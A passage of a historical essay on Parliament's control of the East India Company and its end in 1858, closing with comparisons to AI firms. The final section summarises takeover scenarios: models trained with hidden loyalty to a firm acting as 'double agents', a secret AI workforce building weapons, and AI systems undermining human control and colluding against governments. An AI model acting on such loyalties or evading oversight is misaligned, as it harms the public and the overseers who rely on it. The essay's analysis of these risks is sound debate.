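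Wellesley's conquests partly had London's support. Dundas shared his fear of the French, and ministers made him a marquess for conquering Mysore. The directors disliked his spending and his favours to private traders, but they could not remove him while the Board protected him. Ministers turned against him when the Maratha war became expensive and started to go badly. In 1805 they sent Cornwallis to replace him and make peace. Cornwallis died within months, and the settlement that followed returned some land to Maratha rulers but left most of the conquests in place. In 1808 the Commons voted by a wide margin against condemning Wellesley's treatment of Awadh.

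The ban on conquest failed mainly because Parliament attached no reliable penalty to it. Replacing the governor-general did curb conquest in 1805, but most of the fighting was over by then, and it worked only because ministers wanted it to.

### Opening the Indian trade in 1813

Before Parliament could end the Company's privileges, the act of 1793 required three years' notice, and the state had to repay the money it still owed from its old loans. In April 1811 the chancellor of the exchequer moved to give notice that the government would pay off the remaining £1,207,559 in April 1814, according to Hansard. Merchants outside the Company, many of them in ports other than London, campaigned to open the Indian trade.

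The Company's wars had left it in a poor position to resist. In Hansard's *Petition from the East India Company*, it told the Commons that its governments in India had drawn bills worth £13.1 million on London since 1807 to repay loans they had raised for defence. It had paid most of these with the help of £1.5 million in Exchequer bills and £2.5 million raised under an act of 1812. It still needed £2.2 million, most of it before March 1814, and asked for permission to borrow again. But it also calculated that the government owed it £2.3 million for supplying the navy and other public services in the East. With money owed in both directions, neither side could easily end the relationship.

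The charter act of 1813 opened trade with India to other merchants but left the Company its monopoly of trade with China. Parliament let the Company govern its territories for another twenty years, without prejudice to "the undoubted sovereignty of the Crown" over them. This settled on paper who was sovereign there, a question North had avoided forty years earlier.

Parliament also ordered the Company to separate the accounts of its government from those of its trade, so that MPs could see whether taxes were supporting the business. The directors had to draw up a plan for the Board to approve, and the two sides argued about it from November 1813 until September 1818. Nogues-Marco finds that an item's place in the accounts often depended on these negotiations rather than on what the money was for. The assets and debts of the government and the trade stayed mixed.

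After the Company's monopoly on trade with India ended in 1813, merchants connected with the private trade gained influence among the directors at the expense of men who had served in India, according to Philips. By 1832 only half of the thirty directors had lived there, fewer than in 1794. The directors therefore knew less about India even as the Company was becoming more of a government.

### The acts of 1833 and 1853

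In 1833 Parliament completely separated the Company's trade from its government of India by making it give up its China monopoly and stop trading. The Company governed India for another twenty years, with its debts and dividend charged to Indian revenue. The dividend was paid before other charges on that revenue, and Parliament guaranteed it until the shareholders could be bought out after 1874. The Company also had to give Parliament an annual account of each territory's revenue and each presidency's debts.

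The Charter Act of 1833 ended the Company's trade and won the directors' cooperation by guaranteeing shareholders a dividend paid from Indian taxes. Closing the trading business did far more than the accounting rules to end the conflict of interest that Adam Smith had described. But because their income was now secure, the shareholders had little reason to care how well the Company governed.

When the twenty-year term ended in 1853, Parliament's *Charter Act 1853* let the Company continue governing with no fixed term, only "until Parliament shall otherwise provide". Ministers would no longer have to wait for a charter to expire before they changed the system. From April 1854 the Company would have 18 directors instead of 24, and the Crown would appoint some of them.

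Parliament also opened the Indian civil service to competitive examination. The directors had used these posts to reward friends and relations. Some of the most valuable were at Canton, where 12 of the 20 Company men in 1795 were near relatives of directors. Critics of Fox's bill had feared what ministers would do with such jobs, and Pitt had left them with the directors for the same reason. If candidates won their places by examination, neither ministers nor directors could hand them out, so Parliament no longer needed the directors to stop ministers from filling the posts.

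### Tighter control and continued conquest

The acts can be read as a steady tightening of control. Parliament took a share of the Company's revenue in 1767, supervised the Company from 1773, directed its government from 1784, and later removed its trade and its patronage. Parliament rarely gave back a power it had taken. Ilbert concludes from this history that when a chartered company comes to govern a large territory, the state soon has to accept financial responsibility for it and then take direct control. He notes that the Company first appealed to Parliament for help only seven years after it was granted the diwani.

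On the other reading, Parliament's control made little difference in India. The Company's territory grew much faster after Parliament condemned conquest than before. By 1849 the Company had broken the Marathas' power and annexed Sind and the Punjab.

These readings conflict only if Parliament and ministers wanted the conquests to stop. Sometimes they did, as in 1805, but often they wanted security against France or Russia and were willing to let Indian taxpayers pay for it. Mann thinks that parliamentary control of the Company's finances helped British expansion, because it turned the debts of a shaky trading company into a funded public debt. Pitt's arrangement for controlling the Company also let a minister start a war without most of the directors knowing. In 1838 the Board's president, Sir John Hobhouse, backed an invasion of Afghanistan and sent the orders through the Secret Committee.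 He later said that he had done it without the knowledge of the Court of Directors.

The controls worked best when they gave someone in London both information and the power to act on it. The Company had to accept supervision in 1773 because it needed loans, but a loan gave ministers leverage only until the Company repaid it. Access to the Company's letters and accounts became much more useful once the Board could rewrite the replies. Parliament separated trade from government only by ending the Company's trade, after accounting rules had failed to do so.

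Control over the highest appointments was the most direct way to influence events in India, because the governor-general had to act before anyone in London could advise him. Ministers usually chose him, but the directors had kept the right to recall him. In 1844 they recalled Lord Ellenborough, who had annexed Sind and treated them with contempt. Earlier, as head of the Board of Control, he had held their Secret Committee to its narrowest role. The ministry objected to his recall but could not prevent it, and his successor kept Sind.

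## What ended Company rule in 1858 and what the Crown took over

In 1853 Parliament let the Company go on governing India but gave it no fixed term. Some MPs already expected to end its rule before long. They got their chance in 1858, after most of the Bengal army had rebelled.

### The rebellion of 1857

The rebellion began in May 1857 at Meerut, a garrison town near Delhi. Indian soldiers there had refused cartridges that they believed contained cow and pig fat, which would have defiled both Hindus and Muslims. When the army imprisoned the men who refused, their comrades freed them, killed British officers and civilians, and went to Delhi. There they declared allegiance to the Mughal emperor, who was living on a Company pension. Other regiments across northern India joined the rebellion, and the fighting went on into 1859.

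Few British troops were nearby. The National Army Museum puts the Bengal army at 159,000 men in 1857, of whom 24,000 were European. After annexing the Punjab in 1849, the Company had cut the number of royal regiments in India to save money and to send men to the Crimean War.

People have argued ever since about whether the rising was a mutiny or a popular revolt. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Sepoy Mutiny*, it was a popular uprising in some important areas, but many Indians remained loyal and several princes stayed neutral. In a Commons debate that the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition reproduces from a newspaper, the Company director Ross Mangles called it "nothing more than a military mutiny". He denied that the annexation of Awadh in 1856 had contributed much to it, while Sir John Pakington, another MP, thought the annexation deeply unjust. Mangles had an interest in calling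 it a mutiny, because a revolt by soldiers alone would not call into question how the Company had treated everyone else.

The distinction is less clear than he suggested. So many Bengal sepoys came from Awadh that grievances there about land or status were also grievances in the army. Annexation probably also ended the sepoys' privilege of taking family lawsuits to the Company's resident. Sepoys and civilians both feared that the British meant to convert them to Christianity. The value of a sepoy's pay had also long been falling, so Lumen Learning's *The Great Uprising of 1857* reasonably attributes the rebellion to an accumulation of causes.

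The Madras and Bombay armies mostly stayed loyal. Their more mixed recruitment may have helped, but they were also farther from Awadh and the early fighting, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered more. The British used troops from both armies against the rebels, and being able to do this was one reason they had kept the three armies separate.

The Company could not afford the war, which pushed its budget deep into deficit.

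### Palmerston's case against "double government"

Hansard's *Commons Chamber* records that on 12 February 1858 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, asked the Commons for leave to introduce a bill transferring the government of India to the Crown. He objected that ministers answered to Parliament for India but shared control of it with Company directors who did not. Shareholders who might know nothing about India elected most of the directors, and the directors could recall a governor-general whom ministers had chosen. Palmerston did not accuse the Company of any "delinquency".

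Palmerston also thought the system slow, because despatches went back and forth between the Board of Control in Westminster and the Company's offices in the City, and each side altered them. He told MPs that if twenty gentlemen who generally agreed with one another were split into two groups of ten at opposite ends of London, the groups would probably reach different conclusions on any difficult question, and their compromise might be worse than either conclusion.

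He offered little evidence that this had hurt the war effort. His only recent example was that the Company, not the government, hired the ships that took troops to India. Thomas Baring, an MP who wanted to postpone any change, asked which of the government's measures the directors had obstructed. Hansard's *House Of Commons* shows Colonel Sykes, a director, challenging ministers in much the same way. Baring also reminded the House that only five years before, its own committee had advised against changing the system.

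The argument about responsibility was stronger. Sir Erskine Perry, a former judge at Bombay, said that ministers had all the political power over India without having to answer for it. He pointed out that Parliament still did not know who was to blame for the invasion of Afghanistan twenty years earlier. MPs could hardly punish anyone for that disastrous war without knowing who had started it. A former head of the Board of Control had claimed the decision as his own, but a former member of the council in India had recently said that the government there began the war.

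### Mill's defence of the Company

The philosopher John Stuart Mill drafted the Company's reply, a petition that reached the Commons three days before Palmerston spoke. According to Victorian Web, Mill had risen to be the Company's examiner of Indian correspondence. The Online Library of Liberty reproduces the petition and part of his longer memorandum on the Company's improvements in India.

Mill argued that ministers had shared responsibility for India since they set up the Board of Control, and that they had "the deciding voice". They could make the directors consider any subject and could rewrite any despatch. If the government of India had failed, he reasoned, ministers must have had a part in every mistake. He therefore saw no sense in abolishing the Company's role, since the Company might be blameless, and giving all its power to ministers, who must share the blame. Anyone who expected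 this to improve the government of India, Mill wrote, had to believe that a minister had governed badly because he had experienced advisers.

Palmerston and Mill largely agreed that ministers already had the final say, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Hansard records one MP telling the Commons in 1853 that the directors were "nothing but a screen" hiding the real government. Mill warned that if the directors went, ministers would appoint a council to advise them, and that a council too weak to check ministers would itself "be a screen". Its members' experience would make a minister's decisions look prudent even when the members had no real part in them.

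He therefore set out conditions for any replacement council. Most of its members should hold their seats independently of the minister, who should have to give written reasons for overruling them. The council should also draft the despatches, because people think harder when they propose something than when they only approve it.

Other parts of the petition were weaker. The Company began by claiming that it had acquired India at its own expense and that India had cost the British Treasury nothing for a century. Acton Ayrton, an MP who had lived in India, replied that the Company had taken Calcutta with the help of the king's army and navy, had recovered Madras under a peace treaty with France, and had received Bombay from the Crown. He also pointed out that between 1813 and 1833 the Company had made £22 million from its monopoly of trade with China. British tea drinkers had paid that money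 through higher prices, and so had in effect subsidised the Company's government of India.

In the memorandum, Mill argued that most of India's revenue was hardly a tax, because the land revenue took what a cultivator would otherwise have paid a private landlord as rent, and foreigners paid for the opium. He thought only the salt tax was objectionable in principle. Ayrton answered that the government left cultivators so little that they had nothing to pay the salt tax with. Mill's argument works only if the government takes no more than a fair rent, and he admitted that the Company had often taken more in its earlier years. He said that new assessments would take half the land's net produce instead of two-thirds. That was an improvement, but half would still have been a heavy charge on a peasant who owned his land.

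### Whether Parliament or the sepoys ended the Company's rule

The Commons let Palmerston introduce his India bill, but he lost office a week later after being defeated on an unrelated bill about conspiracies to murder, which he had introduced under French pressure (The Spectator, *Postscript*). The Conservatives who replaced him had opposed his India bill, but on 26 March Benjamin Disraeli presented one of their own, with a tribute to the Company, according to The Spectator. He argued that the earlier vote had left the Company too weak to deal with the dangers that remained. Both main parties had now tried to abolish the Company's government within two months, and its defenders could do little except petition for delay. A third bill finally passed, and Hansard records that Palmerston gave it his "cordial and hearty assent".

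Parliament seems to have controlled the Company already before 1858. Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* takes this view of the earlier charter acts and describes the Company as a shadow of its former self by 1853. There is some evidence that ministers in 1853 meant to go further. The night before Palmerston's speech, Baring was surprised to hear a minister say that the 1853 cabinet had discussed a transfer to the Crown and had expected its reforms to lead to one eventually.

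The rebellion, rather than Parliament's control, explains why Company rule ended in 1858. Parliament had the same powers in 1853, but left the Company in place after a long inquiry. Palmerston said that institutions tended to survive until an emergency exposed their faults, and compared the rebellion with the Crimean War, which had forced ministers to reorganise the military departments. Without the rebellion, the Company might well have governed for another decade.

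The sepoys' rebellion only partly explains why Company rule ended. The Company's government was damaged but still working when Parliament abolished it, and two of its three armies had mostly stayed loyal. The rebels were fighting British rule, which Parliament continued under another name. Ministers had also helped to cause the rebellion, since they shared control over the annexations. One MP, Vansittart, called it "insane" to annex one kingdom after another without enough European troops to hold them.

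The rebellion determined when the Company lost India, but earlier acts had already established that the Crown would take over and made the transfer easy. The Board of Control already supervised the government and dealt with its correspondence, and the Company legally held India in trust for the Crown. In 1773 ministers had no department for India and little information about it, so they would have found it much harder to take over if the Company's army had collapsed then.

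### What Parliament transferred

Parliament set out the terms in *An Act for the better Government of India*, which became law on 2 August 1858 and took effect about a month later.

| What the Company had | What Parliament did with it |
|---|---|
| Territory and powers of government | Gave them to the Queen |
| Taxes and other Indian revenue | Gave them to the Queen, to spend only on the government of India |
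| Army and navy | Made them the Queen's, on the same pay and terms, at India's expense |
| Officials in India | Kept them in their posts and protected their pensions |
| Orders, treaties and contracts | Kept them in force |
| Land, money and stores | Gave them to the Queen for the government of India |
| Debts | Charged them to Indian revenue alone |
| Records | Gave them to the new minister, except those about shareholdings and dividends |
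| Stock and dividend | Left them with the shareholders |

A secretary of state for India took over the powers of both the directors and the Board of Control. A council of fifteen advised him, and at least nine members normally had to have worked or lived in India for ten years. The directors elected seven of the first members from among current and former directors, and the Crown chose the other eight. Mill had wanted a majority who did not owe their seats to the minister, and the seven elected members were one short of that. But members could not sit in Parliament, and they could be removed only if both Houses voted for it.

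The secretary of state could overrule the council on most questions, though he had to record his reasons if a majority objected in writing. He could not spend Indian revenue without a majority vote of the council. On paper this was a stronger check than the directors had, since the Board could overrule them on revenue. But he could send secret orders without showing them to the council, much as the Board had sent secret orders through the directors' Secret Committee.

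Parliament also tried to make secret wars harder. If ministers ordered hostilities to begin, they had to tell Parliament within about three months. They also needed the consent of both Houses to spend Indian revenue on a campaign beyond the frontier, unless they were resisting an invasion or faced some other "sudden and urgent Necessity". Parliament's 1784 ban on conquest had contained a similar exception, which Wellesley had used to justify extensive conquests.

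The Crown kept together the powers that the Company had combined. One government still collected the land tax, sold opium, ran the courts and commanded the army, and the taxes still paid for the soldiers. Parliament gave Indian taxpayers no vote on the budget, and they had to pay even the salaries of the secretary of state and his council in London. Palmerston had said that, as far as India was concerned, the "only difference" would be who signed the next despatch and who received the reply.

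He understated the change in Britain. MPs could now question one minister about anything the government of India did, and that minister had to give them audited accounts and an annual report on the country's "moral and material Progress". This made the government of India more accountable, but to people who did not live under it.

The Crown also drew more power from prestige than the Company ever had. The Company had borrowed the prestige of the Mughal emperor, whom the British now sent into exile. Palmerston expected Indian princes to respect a queen far more than a company of merchants, and thought her name would be worth "a large reinforcement of troops". Baring doubted it, and asked whether the governor-general or the commander-in-chief had said anything of the kind. Like Mill, he feared that Indians would take the change as the start of an attack on their religions. To prevent this,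 the Queen promised in her proclamation not to interfere with anyone's beliefs. Lord Canning, the governor-general, read it out at a grand assembly on 1 November 1858, according to Brereton's *The White Mutiny*. The assembly was at Allahabad, where Clive had once negotiated with the emperor for the diwani.

### The European soldiers' protest

In his February speech, Palmerston said that Company soldiers who disliked the transfer ought "in common justice" to get their discharge. Parliament left this out of the act, which declared that the Company's forces now belonged to the Queen and were as obliged to serve her as they had been to serve the Company.

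The Company's European soldiers refused to accept this in 1859. They wanted either their release or the bounty a new recruit would have received for joining the Queen's service. At some stations the protests turned into open rebellion and violence. The government gave in and promised a discharge and free passage home to any man who wanted them. The encyclopedia article *White mutiny* reports that 10,116 officers and men left, and that only 2,809 of them re-enlisted in the British army. In 1845 the Company's whole European force had been only about a third larger than the number who left, so the loss was serious even if the force had grown since.

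Parliament could transfer the Company's land and money by passing a law, but transferring its soldiers was harder. The government gave way to the European soldiers partly because it could not safely use force against them. It had relied on European troops to suppress the sepoys, and it trusted no other troops as much.

The government then moved the remaining European soldiers into the British army, so India no longer had a separate European force. The Indian army became smaller, as Palmerston had predicted, and the government kept roughly one British soldier in India for every two Indian soldiers. It took most of the artillery away from Indian troops and recruited more men from the Punjab and fewer from Awadh. The higher proportion of British soldiers made another mutiny less dangerous but cost more, and Indian taxpayers still paid for the whole army. The three presidency armies stayed separate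 until 1895.

### The dividend and the end of the Company

The shareholders lost their say in the government of India but kept all their income, because in 1833, when the Company gave up its trade, Parliament had guaranteed them a dividend from Indian revenue. Mill's petition valued the commercial assets the Company handed over at £15,858,000, much more than it would eventually cost to repay the shareholders' capital. The shareholders had in effect exchanged a business for an annuity, and in 1858 Parliament treated the dividend as a debt it had to honour.

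Parliament probably had a practical reason too. The new government needed to borrow, and breaking a promise to the Company's investors would have alarmed lenders. The British Library's *Acts relating to India* shows that in April 1859 Parliament authorised the secretary of state to raise money in Britain for the government of India. But concern for credit does not explain why India had to pay. Parliament could have met the dividend, or some of the cost of the rebellion, from British taxes, but it charged all the Company's debts to India, whose people had no part in either bargain.

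The Company survived but did little more than pay dividends. Parliament allowed its board to shrink to six directors and no longer required them to hold quarterly meetings. It also let the secretary of state pay for the Company's bookkeeping out of Indian revenue. Indian taxpayers had been paying the shareholders for forty years when the government bought out the stock in 1874 and the Company dissolved.

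## The lessons drawn from the Company for AI firms

In *The Anarchy*, his 2019 book on the Company, the historian William Dalrymple wrote that Facebook and Shell, thankfully, had no infantry. By August 2026 he was calling this "the innocent conclusion of a more innocent age" in a New York Times op-ed reprinted by DT Next. Several other writers now use the Company's history to argue about the firms that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

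### Stanger on the gradual transfer of public functions

The political scientist Allison Stanger compared AI firms to the Company in a 2025 essay, which The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* reproduces at length. ("Raj" is a common name for British rule in India.) She describes how the Company started with a right to trade, then gained a right to mint coins, and eventually controlled the taxes of about 20 million people. She says this happened so gradually that few people noticed.

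Stanger thinks AI firms are taking over public functions in the same way the Company did, but in months. A firm offers to do a public task more efficiently, and each success becomes a reason to give it more authority. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led in 2025. Its staff asked for access to federal payment systems to look for waste, and within weeks they could reportedly alter government databases.

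Her account fits Bengal less well than it fits the Company's legal powers, which the Crown granted one by one over the seventeenth century. The Company governed little more than a few ports for about a century, then gained a huge province within nine years by winning battles. People in London also noticed. Clive's agent warned Pitt in 1759 that the Company might take Bengal, and the House of Commons decided on an inquiry about fifteen months after it did. The slow growth still mattered, because the Company already had forts, soldiers and a charter when the chance came. But someone watching only for a gradual transfer of functions could miss a sudden gain like Bengal.

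In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) objects that one firm trains the model, owns the computers it runs on and rewrites the rules for using it. Users cannot move their history from one firm's system to a competitor's. As a remedy, she proposes a federation of small AI systems that public libraries and similar bodies would run for their own communities. Users could move their data between providers, operators could not read what users did, and only the most dangerous capabilities would require proof of identity. She estimates that the first 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

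Stanger considers the right to leave the most important, because a person who cannot leave is, she says, a subject and not a citizen. The experience of Bengal's weavers supports her, since they became poorer when the Company stopped them from selling to anyone else. But the Company could do that because it controlled the government. A legal right to sell elsewhere would have helped the weavers little without a court strong enough to enforce it.

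### Dalrymple on mastering corporations

Dalrymple thinks technology firms are following the Company's path at increasing speed. He compares their market values, lobbying and military work with the Company's. He worries about their effect on their home countries as much as on people abroad. His best example is the Tea Act of 1773. The Company had just needed a public loan and had unsold tea in its London warehouses, so Parliament let it ship tea directly to America and undercut the merchants there. Men in Boston threw the tea into the harbour that December, and the colonies declared independence within three years.

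Parliament passed the Tea Act to help one company sell its surplus tea, because that company had become too important to fail. Dalrymple goes too far when he writes that the act cost Britain thirteen colonies, since the colonists had other grievances. He also exaggerates the Company's strength in Parliament when he says that about one in twenty MPs sat on its board. That would be 28 MPs, and the board had only 24 members.

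Dalrymple is more hopeful than Stanger. He writes that "states can master corporations", and cites both the end of Company rule in 1858 and China's recent treatment of its technology firms. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them. By Dalrymple's count, Britain took 85 years to regain control of the Company, and by then the Company had done its damage in India. He thinks governments still have the means to control large firms but lack the nerve.

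The Crown's takeover of the Company's rule in India in 1858 is weaker evidence than he suggests. Ministers had already supervised the Company for more than seventy years, and most of its largest army had just rebelled. Above all, the Company's soldiers were on another continent, while its directors and shareholders lived under Parliament's laws. The Company could lobby Parliament and embarrass it but could not have used force against it, so the British state never had to subdue a company that was powerful at home.

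### Cotra on a small lead that becomes a large one

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes how a firm might become that strong. Cotra does not rely on the Company's history, but starts from the idea that people will need AI to defend themselves against AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI can already find weaknesses in software faster than people can repair them, so developers use AI for the repairs. Cotra expects auditors, police forces and eventually every army to depend on AI in the same way.

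The leading firms are only a few months apart, which makes little difference while progress is fairly steady. But once AI can do AI research as well as people can, each improvement may speed up the next, and the leader could pull further ahead in ability even if its lead in time stayed the same. If research ran ten times faster, a lead of three months would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Everyone else's AI might then be too weak to defend against the leader's, and people would have to rely on the leading firm to protect them from its own AI.

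Cotra sees two ways the firm could use this position. It could sell its AI to the police and the army after training it to be loyal to the firm or its chief executive, so that the government would in effect depend on double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use "a vast army of superintelligent labor" to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

The first has a close precedent in the Peshwa's contingent, which sided with its British officers when the Peshwa fought the Company in 1817. The second has no good precedent. The Company mostly outlasted its rivals by having more revenue and credit, and this took decades, during which the rivals could see what they faced.

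Cotra accepts that no AI firm is far ahead. Parekh (2026), in a November 2026 newsletter in *AI*, gives Anthropic and OpenAI identical scores for their models and values both at more than a trillion dollars. But Cotra's claim is about what happens after AI speeds up research, and scores for today's public models cannot settle that. A better objection is that research also needs chips and experiments, which AI may not be able to speed up as much. Cotra acknowledges that her argument depends heavily on how fast progress becomes.

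Close rivals might also be a weaker safeguard than they seem. The competitor that Parliament authorised in 1698 eventually merged with the Company, and the Company's men at Madras copied the French practice of lending troops to Indian princes.

### Cotra's two remedies and what they would cost

Governments could try to keep several firms at the same level. Cotra is doubtful, because a closer race leaves each firm less time to make its AI safe and the balance would be hard to engineer. A reader of her essay, Nate Sharpe, suggested preventing AI from matching human researchers. Cotra is more interested in two other measures.

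Cotra proposes a rule that firms must sell to the public any model they use internally. A firm could then no longer keep a secret AI workforce, and its rivals, the police and the army could all buy the same model. But criminals could buy it too, and Stanger argues that nobody should give an unidentified person access to a system that could help make a pathogen. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its most capable model and offered it only to about 50 vetted partners. Under Cotra's rule, it would have had to sell that model to everyone or stop using it. A firm with more computers would also still have an advantage under the rule, since it could run many more copies than its customers could afford.

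Cotra's other measure is to require firms to train their models to obey the law rather than the firm. Firms would also need internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training a model to do otherwise. This would give an AI workforce something like a soldier's duty to refuse an unlawful order. But the law is often unclear where it matters most. Lord Wellesley got round Parliament's ban on conquest by deciding that Mysore was preparing to attack, and a law-abiding model in his service would have had to judge whether he was right. The measure also gives little protection against a government that can change the law.

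Both measures need an outside body to check that firms comply. Parliament's experience suggests that this body would need expertise and power as well as access. Parliament could demand the Company's ledgers, but they were too unreliable to show that insolvency was coming. An inspector of AI firms would have a similar problem if a model had a hidden loyalty that did not show up in its ordinary behaviour, and would probably need to examine how the firm had trained the model.

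### Whether firms and states are really opponents

A reader who signs as Linch replied to Cotra that governments are more likely to nationalize AI firms, partly or fully, than to lose to them. States have armies and police, and they can seize a firm's offices and data centres. In *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum of short essays (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that competition with China has led the US government to conscript technology firms into its own strategy. Maha Rafi Atal suggests in the same forum that the owners of these firms do not need private armies, because they can use the state's.

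Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, think one side can gain without the other losing. They sort the relationship into four kinds of action and give an example of each.

| Action | Singh and Reuel's case |
|---|---|
| A state strengthens firms | The US government removes AI rules and backs the building of data centres |
| A state weakens firms | The European Union imposes duties on large platforms and AI systems, with heavy fines |
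| A firm strengthens a state | DeepSeek, a Chinese AI firm, censors its models' answers and supplies surveillance systems |
| A firm weakens a state | Meta's platforms give foreign campaigns a way to interfere in elections |

At different times, the Company lent the Crown money and paid heavy duties, and the navy protected its ships. Caplan and Mateen's *Global health suffers when corporate AI sovereigns reign* describes more than a century in which the Crown and the Company both gained, until by the middle of the eighteenth century the Company was often working against the Crown's aims.

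Singh and Reuel admit that they cannot measure how much power either side gains. They also warn that a government that uses a firm's technology for surveillance may gain power at first and later find that it cannot govern without that technology. But their scheme leaves out everyone except the firm and the state, and cooperation between the two is reassuring only to people who have some control over one of them. The Company and the British government were most useful to each other when they shared the proceeds of Bengal's taxes, and the people who paid those taxes gained nothing from the partnership.

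### Users and countries with little leverage

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman is concerned with people who lack that control. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between America and China or rich and poor countries. Companies released all but three of the dozens of important AI models that Stanford University's index tracked for 2022. Users want AI to be safe and fair but have almost no influence over the firms, which have the influence but little reason to limit their own profits.

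Chesterman compares technology firms with the Company in the early nineteenth century, when he says it controlled half of global trade. That figure is hard to believe, since the Company's monopoly covered only Britain's trade with Asia. He accepts that technology firms today lack the Company's economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. He argues that a firm too big to regulate is simply too big, but finds that only China has managed to break up its technology firms.

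*The Invisible Charter*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the comparison to countries that cannot build or inspect advanced AI themselves. It describes a "Dependency Erosion Pipeline" in which a country first relies on a foreign firm's systems for technical work, then has to accept the norms built into them, and finally loses some of its ability to think and decide for itself. To counter this, it proposes giving poorer countries fairer access to computing power, making firms disclose how their models behave, and guaranteeing that customers can switch to another system.

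This resembles the way Awadh's payments for Company troops left its nawabs too weak to refuse further demands. But the Company could take half their land because its army was already in Awadh. An AI firm cannot send troops to collect a debt from a foreign country, though a country that stops paying may lose services it badly needs.

An AI firm may not control the supply of its own models. According to Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. If so, a country that depended on those models was relying on the American government as much as on the company.

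### Charters, rulers and letters

Firms that sell AI have no royal charter granting them powers of war and justice, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, thinks this difference is decisive. His government has proposed a law that would let AI agents run companies with no human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", a reference to the capital that the Dutch East India Company built after burning the port of Jayakarta in 1619. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), Milei answered that the Dutch state was to blame because it had given its company an army and a territory to govern. An ordinary company, he wrote, is subject to the law and can never have a government's monopoly of power.

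The English Company's history only partly supports this. The Crown gave it the right to raise troops and make war, but the Mughal emperor gave it the right to Bengal's taxes. A firm may not need its own government to grant it public powers if a weaker foreign government will.

The charter also gave Parliament a regular chance to change the terms, which it used in 1813, 1833 and 1853. An ordinary company's legal existence does not expire, so a government that wants to renegotiate with an AI firm has to create its own opportunity to do so.

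The strength of the surrounding states matters more than the charter. The Company lost its war against a strong Mughal emperor in 1690 and succeeded only after the empire had broken up. The governments of the United States and China are closer in strength to the emperor of 1690 than to the nawab the Company defeated at Plassey, so for now the comparison fits small, dependent countries better than the firms' home countries. Cotra argues that this could change quickly. The Mughal empire declined mainly because of its own wars and rebellions, whereas in her scenario the firm's progress weakens governments.

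Company officials in Bengal could exceed their orders and present the directors with something already done, because the directors waited ten months for a reply to their letters. AI firms can do the same to governments, though the delay now comes from deciding what to do rather than from travel. A government can order a firm to stop within hours, but Stanger points out that a legislature may take months to hold hearings and write a report, and a firm can change its software overnight.

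An AI firm's own managers could also struggle to control what it does. The Company's directors did not order the conquest of Bengal, and their employees had aims of their own. Cotra thinks AI training could easily create incentives to undermine human control, so that AI systems running rival armies might even cooperate against both governments. If she is right, a chief executive's good intentions would be no better a guide to a firm's actions than the directors' orders were in the 1750s.

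### If AI replaced the soldiers and clerks

The Company needed Indian soldiers, clerks and lenders to rule, so it had to offer them terms they would accept. When most of the Bengal army stopped cooperating in 1857, Company rule ended within about a year.

Cotra's army of AI labour would remove much of this dependence. AI systems don't need pensions, and no village can refuse to supply more of them. Whoever controlled enough of these systems could run an army or a tax office without persuading thousands of people that the work was worth doing. In Atal and colleagues' forum, the political theorist Alina Utrata describes a limited version of this, arguing that control of a government's computers can let someone bypass its officials. Court documents show that Musk's staff could alter the Treasury's payment code, so they might have been able to block spending that Congress had approved, without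 having to persuade any of its members.

The Company's need for human cooperation gave limited protection, mainly to the Indians who worked for it, and even they had to fear the rest of the army. The sepoys' best-known refusals to obey before 1857 were about their own pay, equipment, dress and religion, not taxation in Bengal. During the famine of 1769–70, the Company still found enough people to collect taxes.

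The cost of labour also restrained the Company. Its wars helped drive it into debt, and it had to accept Parliament's supervision in return for a loan. If AI made force cheap, a firm might never need to accept such terms. At present AI is extremely expensive, and Parekh puts the computing commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI at $750 billion or more each. These firms therefore still need money from investors and customers, who can withhold it.

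AI labour could also weaken a ruler's interest in the people it governs. In her essay for the forum, Sarah Logan summarises a theory that states became strong by taxing people to pay for wars, and supported their authority by providing services in return. Adam Smith similarly thought that a ruler who lived on land taxes should want the people to prosper. This incentive did little for Bengal during the famine, but a ruler whose income came mostly from machines would lack even that financial reason to keep people alive and productive.

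AI firms would still depend on others for chips, electricity, data centres and maintenance. Singh and Reuel point out that governments can restrict a firm's access to chips or cut it off from a state-backed grid. They cite a forecast that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double the earlier level. The Company depended on hundreds of thousands of soldiers and their families, who could each withdraw a little of its power, whereas a few governments and suppliers could shut down an AI firm. Their threat would be quicker and stronger than a sepoy's, but ordinary people would have no part in making it. If AI could eventually build chips and run power stations, governments and suppliers would also lose some of their power over AI firms.

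### Whether a state takeover would divide the power

Nationalization would stop a firm from overpowering its government, but the government would then control the firm's AI as well as its own army, courts and taxes. In 1858 the Crown took over the Company's powers without separating them, and Dalrymple notes that the exploitation of India continued much as before. His account shows that a state can take power away from a corporation, but this matters less to people who have no say in how the state then uses that power.

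One of Dalrymple's own examples supports this point. The Pentagon told Anthropic to allow the use of its models for all lawful purposes, but the firm refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Dalrymple contrasts this attempt by the state to remove restraints that a company had placed on itself with 1773, when Parliament stepped in to restrain the East India Company's violence.

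Eighteenth-century politicians worried about this problem, which is partly why Pitt the Younger left most appointments with the directors when ministers took charge of policy. Competitive examinations later ended the directors' control over appointments without handing it to ministers. Cotra's proposal to train AI to obey the law has a similar purpose, since neither a chief executive nor a president could then use the AI however they liked.

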